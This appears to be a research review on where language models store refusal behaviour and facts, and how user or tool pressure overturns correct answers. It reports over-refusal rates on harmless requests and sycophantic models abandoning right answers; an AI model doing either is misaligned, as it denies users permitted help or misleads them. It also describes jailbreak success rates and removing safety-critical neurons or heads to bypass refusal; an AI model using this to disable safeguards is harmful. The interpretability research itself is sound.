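The table gives the results as percentages. Attack success is the share of harmful requests for which a classifier labeled the model's answer unsafe. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declined. StrongREJECT mixes direct and disguised harmful requests, while WildJailbreak contains only adversarial prompts.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
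|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | Imitation | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | Imitation | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | Imitation | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
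| | Imitation with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success throughout, although on StrongREJECT its lead over reasoning was negligible in Qwen. Plain imitation caused the most over-refusal in every model. Adding reasoning nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma, but the model still gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts.

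The training data also differed. Both imitation methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO requires a rejected reply for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built its set of 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset instead. That difference could explain some of ORPO's resistance to attacks and some of its over-refusal.

To see where each method left its mark, the researchers measured the length of the refusal direction at every layer relative to the average length of the vectors there:

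$$\frac{\lVert \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}} \rVert}{\mathrm{avg}\,\lVert h_\ell \rVert}$$

The division keeps longer vectors in later layers from making the direction look stronger than it is. With plain imitation and ORPO, the direction was largest at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen, roughly 60 to 85% of the way through each network. With reasoning, it grew gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. In Gemma, ORPO's direction was largest in the late layers.

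A model's refusal direction depends on its training history as well as its architecture. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

### Layers 8 to 11 and the late layers

Nguyen and colleagues next used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They copied activations from the harmless runs into the harmful runs, so a large effect means a shift from refusing towards complying. The effect peaked in the late layers in all three models, regardless of training method. In Gemma trained by plain imitation, the five layers with the largest effects were the last five.

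The findings that point to layers 8 to 11 and to the end of the network can both be right, because transplantation tests which weights must change for an unaligned model to begin refusing, while patching tests where a different vector would change the outcome of a particular run. If safety training changed only the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, transplants would point to those layers, but replacing the vector at layer 30 would still prevent a refusal.

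The patching method also explains much of the late peak, because replacing the whole vector at the last position always has its full effect at the final layer. Nguyen and colleagues' formula does not specify a token position, but they must have patched only some positions, most likely the last one. Patching every position would have produced the full effect at every layer, whereas their curves vary across layers.

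The rise of the curve is a better guide. When Llama was trained by plain imitation or ORPO, the effect was lowest at layer 12 and then increased gradually. This suggests that the information that determines the outcome reaches the patched position over many layers, starting before the middle of the network.

In nearly all the models, the effect was already positive at the first layer. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned concepts of harm in pre-training, but differences in wording between the paired prompts are a more likely explanation, because a vector at that layer holds little information beyond its own token.

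The researchers patched single components only in the five layers with the largest whole-vector effects, which limits what the results can show. They argued that effects in early layers would reflect inherited concepts of harm rather than the execution of refusal. In Llama trained with reasoning, the last layer's MLP had the largest effect among the components tested, at 0.90. This doesn't show that it matters more than the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, because the search excluded those layers.

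Steering worked better at layers before the patching peak. Nguyen and colleagues steered the models towards refusal at either the five layers where the refusal direction was largest or the five where patching had the most effect. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the first set (layers 22 to 26) lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 36 to 17 per cent, while steering at the second set (layers 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40) lowered it only from 38 to 33 per cent.

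Qwen trained by plain imitation showed a similar difference. A moderate push at the layers with the largest direction lowered attack success from 33 to 16 per cent, while one at the layers with the largest patching effects lowered it only from 31 to 30 per cent. Accuracy on exam questions hardly changed. A stronger push at the layers with the largest direction reduced attack success to 6 per cent but also halved exam accuracy, from 59 to 30 per cent, so some of the apparent gain in safety may have come from damage to the model.

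A push at a late layer can affect only the few layers after it, which probably explains part of the difference. The late push was also weaker relative to the activation vectors, because the researchers did not scale it to their length, which generally grows with depth. Even so, the steering results fit poorly with the idea that the last few layers determine whether the model refuses.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their main findings suggest. The RealSafe transplants locate much of the stored change in the second half of the network, and the steering results point to layers well before the end. The word "middle" adds to the confusion, because Nguyen and colleagues use it for layers 22 to 27 of Llama rather than layers 8 to 11. They have released their models, so a direct comparison should be possible by copying weights from each trained model into its base and checking whether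 the layers that transfer refusal are those where the patching curve rises.

### How few components carry refusal

Nguyen and colleagues argue that after safety training, refusal should not depend on a few components, steering towards safety should leave other abilities intact, and small local edits should be able to correct errors. None of the nine models they trained met all three conditions, which they call an alignment trilemma.

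The models failed in different ways. In Llama trained by plain imitation, a single attention head had the strongest measured effect, and steering the whole vector reduced exam accuracy from 35.5 per cent to zero. In Gemma trained by plain imitation or ORPO, the effects were spread fairly evenly across the components examined, and steering one head had little effect. Training with reasoning made Gemma easier to correct, but the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes more time and computation.

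The first and third conditions are in tension almost by definition, since a local edit can do less when many components contribute. The study covers only three methods and models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, so whether any training method could satisfy all three conditions remains open.

Estimates of how concentrated refusal is depend on what researchers count. Wei and colleagues' figure of about 3 per cent refers to weights. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) summarises several studies of neurons as placing safety in less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters. Nguyen and colleagues cite one finding that 5 per cent of neurons account for over 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety, and a 2026 finding that interfering with a single neuron can bypass refusal. The single-neuron result shows that refusal is fragile, but it doesn't show how much of the network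 refusal uses, because one neuron can interrupt a refusal that many others help to produce.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) concludes that safety relies too much on a small subset of attention heads. Nguyen and colleagues put the number at 50 in Llama models, which would be about 5 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

This appears to conflict with the transplants, in which attention weights transferred few refusals, but both results could hold if refusal depends on heads that safety training barely changed. If the base model already has heads that carry information about the request to the last position, disabling them would disrupt refusal, while copying their aligned versions would add almost nothing.

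The concentration of safety in a few attention heads may also be avoidable. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* introduces a training method that spreads safety over more heads by using dropout, which temporarily switches off parts of a network. The method made models more robust to attacks without reducing their general abilities.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, come closest to comparing safety with general knowledge. They scored neurons and channels by their importance for safety and for general tasks, then sorted them into four groups:

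| Units matter for | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| General ability only | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 70.6% | 85.2% |
| Neither | 14.8% | 6.6% |

Removing the safety-only units, 1.3 per cent of the total, from Llama-2-7B-Chat raised average attack success from 10 to 66 per cent and lowered average accuracy on six general tasks only from 58.3 to 56.9 per cent. Li and Kim set the group sizes by trying different cut-offs and comparing the damage, so each group's share partly reflects that choice. By far the largest group serves both safety and general tasks, so safety relies on more than the 1.3 per cent of units used for it alone.

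Freezing a small group of units only partly preserved refusal when Li and Kim fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.2 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Afterwards it answered 11.9 per cent if no units were frozen, and 3.7 per cent if the safety-only units and a small share of the mixed ones were frozen. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 1.5 to 61.2 per cent without freezing and to 51.4 per cent with it, though limited computing power meant they could freeze units only in the first twelve layers.

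The weights identified as safety-critical also depend on the data used to select them. Li and colleagues selected such weights using different sets of harmful requests. The selections overlapped far more than random ones would, so they do seem to share a core set of weights. But the overlap shrank as the requests in the different sets became less alike, which suggests that each selection included some weights specific to certain kinds of request.

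*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights and finds that helpful and harmful updates overlap strongly. Filtering out the directions relevant to safety would therefore suppress ordinary learning too. This finding is compatible with refusal depending heavily on a few components, because other behaviours may use those components too.

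Li and Kim's table compares refusal, a single behaviour, with general tasks that combine reading, common sense, reasoning and school science, so it does not establish that knowledge is five to ten times less concentrated than safety. Comparing refusal with a single fact would be fairer. One fact could depend on even fewer components than refusal does, while factual knowledge as a whole could occupy much of the network.

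## Tracing, editing and layer-removal experiments on factual knowledge

Researchers estimate where a network stores facts mostly by tracing one fact at a time. A typical experiment gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and tests which parts of the network must work, and in what order, for the model to continue with "Paris".

### From "Tower" to "Paris"

An MLP multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by one matrix, applies a simple function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares this to a lookup. Each key $k_i$ in the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching value $v_i$ in the second raises the tokens that tend to follow that pattern:

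$$m = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

A key that responds to "Eiffel Tower" could thus have a value that pushes the vector towards "Paris". But the first position with access to the whole name is "Tower", and the model must produce the answer a few words later, after "of". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues studied how the information reaches that later position. They blocked parts of GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J on about 1,200 sentences per model that the model normally completed correctly.

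The first stage happens at the subject's last token. The researchers applied the logit lens there and checked how many of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50 per cent. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at this position reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for switching off attention. Early MLPs therefore supply most of the information about the subject encoded at this position.

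Only attention can carry information from earlier words to the last position in the sentence. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the words that express the relation ("is in the city of"), the probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45 per cent. When they blocked attention to the subject, it fell by up to 60 per cent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the last position seems to receive information about the relation before it extracts the answer from the subject.

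Attention heads also play a large part in selecting the answer. In 68 per cent of the sentences, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31 per cent for the MLPs. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector.

Some attention heads appear to store facts themselves. In 30 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, a head's weights already linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45, so a fact about the Eiffel Tower could be stored in both an early MLP and a much later head.

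### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

The best-known depth estimate for facts comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. After a clean run of GPT-2 XL, they add random noise to the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually makes the model lose the answer. They then repeat this corrupted run with one internal vector restored to its clean value. With $o$ as the right answer, the effect of that vector is

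$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention contributions recovered 1.6. Restoring a vector at the prompt's last token in the final layers also had a strong effect, but there the vector already contains the answer.

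The peak at layer 15 does not by itself show which weights hold the fact. Restoring the vector at "Tower" has little effect in a low layer, because "Eiffel" is still noisy and the model has not yet retrieved any information about the subject. Restoring it in a high layer also has little effect, because the attention heads have already copied information from the noisy version. The effect has to peak in between, after the model has gathered information about the subject and before it has finished using it.

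Meng and colleagues then repeated the test, restoring the vector as before but holding the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring them in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding attention in its corrupted state made no comparable difference. Computation in the middle MLPs thus retrieves the fact from the uncorrupted name. Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these MLPs adds some of what the model knows about the subject, and conjectured that any one of them could store any given fact.

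Zhang and Nanda found no clear peak when they replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, so the sharpness of this peak depends on the noise.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test the idea on weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts. The value $v_*$ is an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. A search finds it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a". The edit is

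$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that ordinary text produces, and its inverse keeps the change small for those other keys.

They tested ROME on thousands of false statements. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL in per cent. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last column shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

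| Edit | Same sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before. The edits worked in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change which iconic landmark it names when a prompt starts with Seattle.

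ROME edits generalised best when made at layer 18 and at the subject's last token. Tracing effects had peaked nearby, at layer 15, so Meng and colleagues took this result as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead asked whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicts the layer at which an edit to that fact will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many of these traced to layers outside the usual editing range, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

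ROME still changed these facts. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how much an edit raised the probability of the new answer, and adding the tracing result for each fact increased this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of -0.13).

These numbers partly reflect a ceiling effect. Edits achieved over 96 per cent of the possible gain at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods. The ceiling effect is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

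They also tried tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing or strengthening a known fact. Tracing results never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. The relationship was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles the tracing experiment.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates over several others. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many layers could hold the same fact, but it makes editing a less reliable way to find where the model stores a fact. ROME treats a matrix as a memory whether or not the model used it as one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model without the usual attention and MLP layers. A successful edit shows that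 a fact can be written into a matrix, but the model may have stored the original fact elsewhere.

Tracing also gives different layers for the same fact when the prompt is worded differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The weights were the same each time, so the differences must come from how the model processed each prompt.

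The best reply to Hase and colleagues concerns how long an edit lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports edits to Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B that targeted the components that look up facts rather than those that extract the answer. After these edits, alternative prompts were less likely to bring back the forgotten answers, and retraining on half of the forgotten facts restored the other half slowly or not at all. Edits that located the fact in other ways mainly changed the extraction components, which would leave much of the original information in place. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changes the answer and how far it generalises, but not whether the old answer can be recovered, and knowing the mechanism may matter more for preventing recovery.

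*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers a weaker reply. It studies two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success varied almost identically across layers (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had declined. Even the 0.98 correlation compares two curves across layers, much as Meng and colleagues did, so it does not show that tracing can be used to choose which layer to edit for an individual fact.

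### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) introduced a method for locating facts in individual neurons rather than whole layers. The method scores each neuron by how much it contributes to a correct answer. Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The experiments covered only fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the attempts to update or erase facts were preliminary case studies.

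Editing these neurons worked poorly in GPT-2 XL. As the table shows, the model preferred the new answer in 28.7 per cent of cases after the edit, compared with 22.2 per cent without any edit. A neuron can evidently influence an answer even when editing that neuron does not reliably replace the answer.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether "knowledge" is the right word. Many individual traces don't show the division between early MLPs and late attention that appears in the averages, and the edits behave more like brittle changes to token patterns. The original work on key-value memories had found keys that respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a". A neuron that raises "Paris" after "Eiffel Tower" might be doing something similar. The one-way edits in ROME are another reason for doubt, since a person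 who learned that the tower had moved to Rome would also add it to their list of Roman landmarks.

### Recall in different model families

Newer model families may not recall facts in the same way as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiment on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects, sometimes larger than those of the MLPs.

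In a second test, MLPs mattered more than attention in all three model families, which does not support this contrast. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but kept either the MLP or attention corrupted in the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting the MLP removed 84 per cent of the effect, while corrupting attention removed 8 per cent. The figures were 89 and 11 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 70 and 31 per cent in GPT-2 XL.

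Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a single blocked attention layer, so they set attention outputs to zero across five layers at a time. Early attention again proved important in Qwen. It was also important in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but LLaMA-3.1-8B followed the GPT pattern, so models in the same family can differ.

The zeroing test probably does not show where facts are stored. Early attention carries "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower". Without it, the MLPs would have only "Tower" to work from, and recall would fail even if they stored every fact. A model family that splits names into tokens differently could depend more on this step, and Choe and colleagues raise tokenisation as a possible cause.

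The families differ less in the depth of their important components. At the subject's last token, these components, whatever their type, were in early layers in nearly every model. Versions of Qwen and LLaMA trained further on DeepSeek-R1's outputs generally kept the pattern of their original models, although one 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results.

### Removing whole layers

A cruder approach is to delete a layer and see which abilities get worse. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for every layer of several models and concluded that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones.

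In their most useful experiment, Song and colleagues used different scoring methods on the same questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. Likelihood scoring only checks which answer the model gives the highest probability, while generation scoring requires the model to write an answer. With likelihood scoring, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B lost accuracy mainly when the researchers removed one of the earliest layers. With generation scoring, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses.

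The questions and the stored facts were the same in both tests, so the scoring method alone changed which layers seemed to matter. Likelihood scoring is more forgiving because the right option only has to score higher than a few others, whereas each token in a written answer has to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary. Errors also accumulate over a long reply. If damage to a layer left each token with a 99 per cent chance of being acceptable, a reply of 100 tokens would be free of errors only 37 per cent of the time.

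This makes the contrast between knowledge and reasoning hard to interpret, because Song and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring for the first and generation for the second. The tasks are also an odd test of factual knowledge:

| Task | What the model does | Scoring | Largest reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose a plausible continuation | Likelihood | Early layers, up to 30 points |
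| MathQA | Choose the answer to a maths problem | Likelihood | Early layers, up to 6 points, with losses into the middle |
| Key-value retrieval | Find the value for a given key | Likelihood | First few layers, up to 80 points |
| GSM8K | Solve a maths problem in writing | Generation | In Qwen3-8B, layers 6, 23 and 35, over 50 points |

The first three results are for LLaMA-3.1-8B. HellaSwag tests common sense and MathQA tests calculation. Key-value tasks normally supply the pairs in the prompt, so a model can solve them without recalling anything from training. Reasoning depends on shallower layers as well as deep ones, since layer 6 of Qwen3-8B lies in the first fifth of the network, and LLaMA-3.1-8B was sensitive to losing shallow and middle layers when it solved GSM8K problems step by step.

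A comparison on science questions comes closer to testing factual recall. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered the questions either from memory or with relevant evidence in the prompt. Removing layers hurt its performance less when it had the evidence, especially if the layers were in the middle or deeper part of the model. Presumably, the model uses those layers to recall facts that the prompt doesn't provide. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that knowledge is shallow, although the evidence also made the questions easier.

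Deleting an early layer can disrupt all of a model's abilities, because every later layer receives its output. A large drop in factual recall after such a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores facts in particular.

### Facts a model encodes but does not state

All these methods depend on the model giving the right answer in the first place. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked how much more a model encodes than it states. They measured knowledge of a fact by scoring many possible answers and comparing every correct one with every incorrect one:

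$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are correct, and "Lyon", "London" and "Rome" are not. That gives six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If only "the city of Paris" and "Lyon" are in the wrong order, $K$ is 5/6, or 0.83.

External scores use only the model's token probabilities, including the probability it assigns to "True" when shown an answer. For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's internal vectors to recognise correct answers. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each question.

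The internal score showed more knowledge than any external score in every model, by 40 per cent on average. The gap was 57 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 14 per cent in Llama-3-8B. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The "True" test also shows the model the answer, so the gap can't exist only because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Unlike the external scores, the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, so some of the gap may reflect what it learned about plausible answers.

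Larger models seem to have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98 per cent of the tested facts but fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them directly. Outside researchers cannot read these models' internal vectors, so "encoded" cannot mean quite the same thing here as it does in probing experiments.

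When the models reasoned before answering, the share of facts they failed to recall fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Each reasoning token gives the model another chance to find the fact. When a model reasons at length, identifying the layer at which one token retrieves an answer therefore explains only part of how the model recalls a fact.

The remaining failures depended on how well known a fact was and on the direction of the question. For example, a model may be able to name Seattle when asked where the Space Needle is, but not name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

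### Are facts deep?

A fact probably has no single depth of storage, and the evidence does not support the claim that facts are stored deep in the network. In GPT-2 XL, tracing peaked at a relative depth of 0.31 and edits generalised best at 0.38, both before the middle of the network. These depths may reflect where the model uses its knowledge of a subject more than where it stores it, because edits also work in many other layers. Some later attention heads also contain links between subjects and answers.

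Part of factual recall happens late in the network. In GPT-2 XL, the attention heads whose weights linked subjects to answers were mostly at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.94, and the answer usually reaches the last token in the upper layers. But this late step selects from information that the model has already added to the subject's vector in the early and middle layers. Experiments that read the last token therefore tend to find facts much deeper in the network than experiments that change the subject's vector.

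The early part of recall occurs at about the same depth as layers 8 to 11, where Zong and colleagues' transplants first restored refusals. The models and methods differ too much to show that refusal and facts share a depth, but the overlap does not suggest that refusal sits above or below the facts.

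## Behavioural experiments: how often user pressure overturns correct answers

A model can encode a fact and still answer wrongly, and a user can easily cause this by disagreeing with it. Researchers measure the effect by asking the same questions with and without pressure and counting the changed answers. Reported rates range from about 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, partly because studies apply different kinds of pressure and define a changed answer differently.

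### Four kinds of pressure

The simplest design adds a wrong opinion to the question. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and later researchers have used their test set, SycophancyEval. In Feng and colleagues' version, the user adds "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious what you think".

In a second design, the model answers correctly and the user then proposes a wrong correction. SycEval (2025), a benchmark of medical and mathematical questions, varies when the user pushes back and how strongly, with four levels of rebuttal, according to an audit in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). The timing matters because a model that has already answered has to contradict its own text to agree with the user.

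In a third design, the user expresses doubt, for example by asking "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites an experiment in which models changed 46 per cent of their answers after this question, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

In the fourth experiment, Chen and colleagues found that all three of their models gave in more often when the user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when they stated it once.

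The counting rules matter as much as the pressure. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly twice, the second time with the options swapped, which removes many lucky guesses. But they counted a question as overturned if at least one of the wrong opinions they tried changed the answer. If each of three wrong opinions had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the rate would be

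$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

A researcher who tried one opinion per question would report 20 per cent for the same model.

Some rates of giving in to users count changes from wrong to right, which Yang and colleagues call progressive, as well as changes from right to wrong, which they call regressive. According to the summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), models in SycEval gave in to the user in 58.2 per cent of cases but abandoned a correct answer in only 14.7 per cent.

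### Rates in 2026

Simply questioning an answer has a smaller effect in some newer tests. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, depending on the model, while a false claim by the user changed 15 to 34 per cent. Regressive changes, from a correct answer to a wrong one, ranged from 13 to 27.5 per cent, with 18 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The tasks differ from those behind the 46 per cent, so the gap does not show that models have improved.

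*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made seven of the eight significantly more likely to be cold or paternalistic. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate without this instruction and by far the most cold or paternalistic failures, at 26.4 per cent compared with at most 5.5 per cent for the others. *FIGS* scores conversations against a set of behavioural rules, so its rates do not measure how often models abandon correct answers. The results do show that sycophancy persists in the newest models and that a prompt can reduce it without changing the weights.

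### Who applies the pressure

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied the source of that answer. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) The 400 questions covered history, government and philosophy, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered all of them correctly with a probability above 0.8 when no wrong answer was suggested.

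In one condition, an impatient user insisted on the wrong answer. In others, a "jury" of three other language models generated arguments for it. These arguments appeared in the user's message, in the tested model's own earlier turns, or as tool output. The jury also generated weak versions with deliberately near-nonsensical reasoning.

| Source of the wrong answer | Yield (%) | Probe still reads the right answer (%) |
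|---|---|---|
| Tool output, weak arguments | 99.75 | 0.5 |
| Tool output, strong arguments | 98.0 | 0.8 |
| Model's own earlier turns, strong arguments | 97.75 | 1.5 |
| Model's own earlier turns, weak arguments | 93.0 | 5.5 |
| Named models quoted by the user, strong arguments | 75.75 | 18.8 |
| User's assertion alone | 44.0 | 35.5 |
| Unnamed arguments quoted by the user, strong | 35.75 | 63.0 |
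| Named models quoted by the user, weak arguments | 30.25 | 53.0 |

Kumarappan and Mujoo measured "yield" from the model's internal activations, not from the answers it wrote. They ended each prompt with "The correct answer is (" and read the activation vector at layer 25 of 32. They counted a question as overturned if this vector was closer to the average vector for the wrong answer than to the average for the right one.

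As a separate check, the researchers trained the probe on vectors from prompts without pressure to read which of the four answers the model favoured, then applied it unchanged to the final layer under pressure. If pressure merely scrambled the vectors, the probe's accuracy would fall towards 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. With strong arguments in the tool output, it fell to 0.8 per cent, so the vectors must have pointed consistently towards another answer.

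The 44 per cent for the user's assertion is harder to interpret. A vector that held no information about the answer would be closer to the wrong average about half the time. When Kumarappan and Mujoo applied the same measure at a token position where they had not calibrated it, every condition gave between 43.5 and 48.5 per cent, and they treat those values as an artefact. The probe stayed above chance, at 35.5 per cent. The assertion clearly disturbed the model's answer, but it may not have moved the model to the user's choice on 44 per cent of the questions.

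Hostility seems to matter less than a plain statement of the answer. The sentence "The correct answer is X", with no arguments or jury, produced a yield of 64 per cent, well above that of the impatient user. Claiming agreement also had a large effect. When the researchers added a line saying that all three perspectives agreed, the yield for the unnamed strong arguments rose from 35.75 to 81 per cent. With four models quoted in the user's message, the yield was 12.75 per cent if three argued for the wrong answer and 80.25 per cent if all four did. When the four appeared in the model's own earlier turns instead, the yield was 60.25 per cent with three arguing for the wrong answer.

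Roughly a fifth of the supposedly strong arguments accidentally supported the right answer, so the results don't show that nonsense persuades better than argument. On questions without this flaw, strong arguments in the tool output overturned the correct answer 100 per cent of the time.

The yield to the user's assertion varied by subject. It was 34 per cent for biology, 65.5 per cent for questions that need calculation and 78 per cent for a small set of computer science questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model can check a stored fact against the user's claim fairly directly, while an answer it has to work out takes several steps and is easier to disrupt. The yield also varied widely between models. On humanities questions, the same assertion had a yield of 8 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, 51 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 65.5 per cent in Mistral-7B.

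### Whether preference training is the cause

Kumarappan and Mujoo also compared base and post-trained models in four families, using questions that both versions answered confidently. Across three kinds of jury, the base model's yield was at least as high as the post-trained model's in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the jury was placed in the model's own earlier turns, the yield was 92 per cent in the Qwen base model and 38 per cent after post-training. Preference training therefore can't be the only cause, and in this case post-training as a whole reduced the yield.

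None of these comparisons used a single user's opinion, though. A text in which three sources all answer "A" will often continue with "A", so a base model could copy the jury's answer without deferring to a user.

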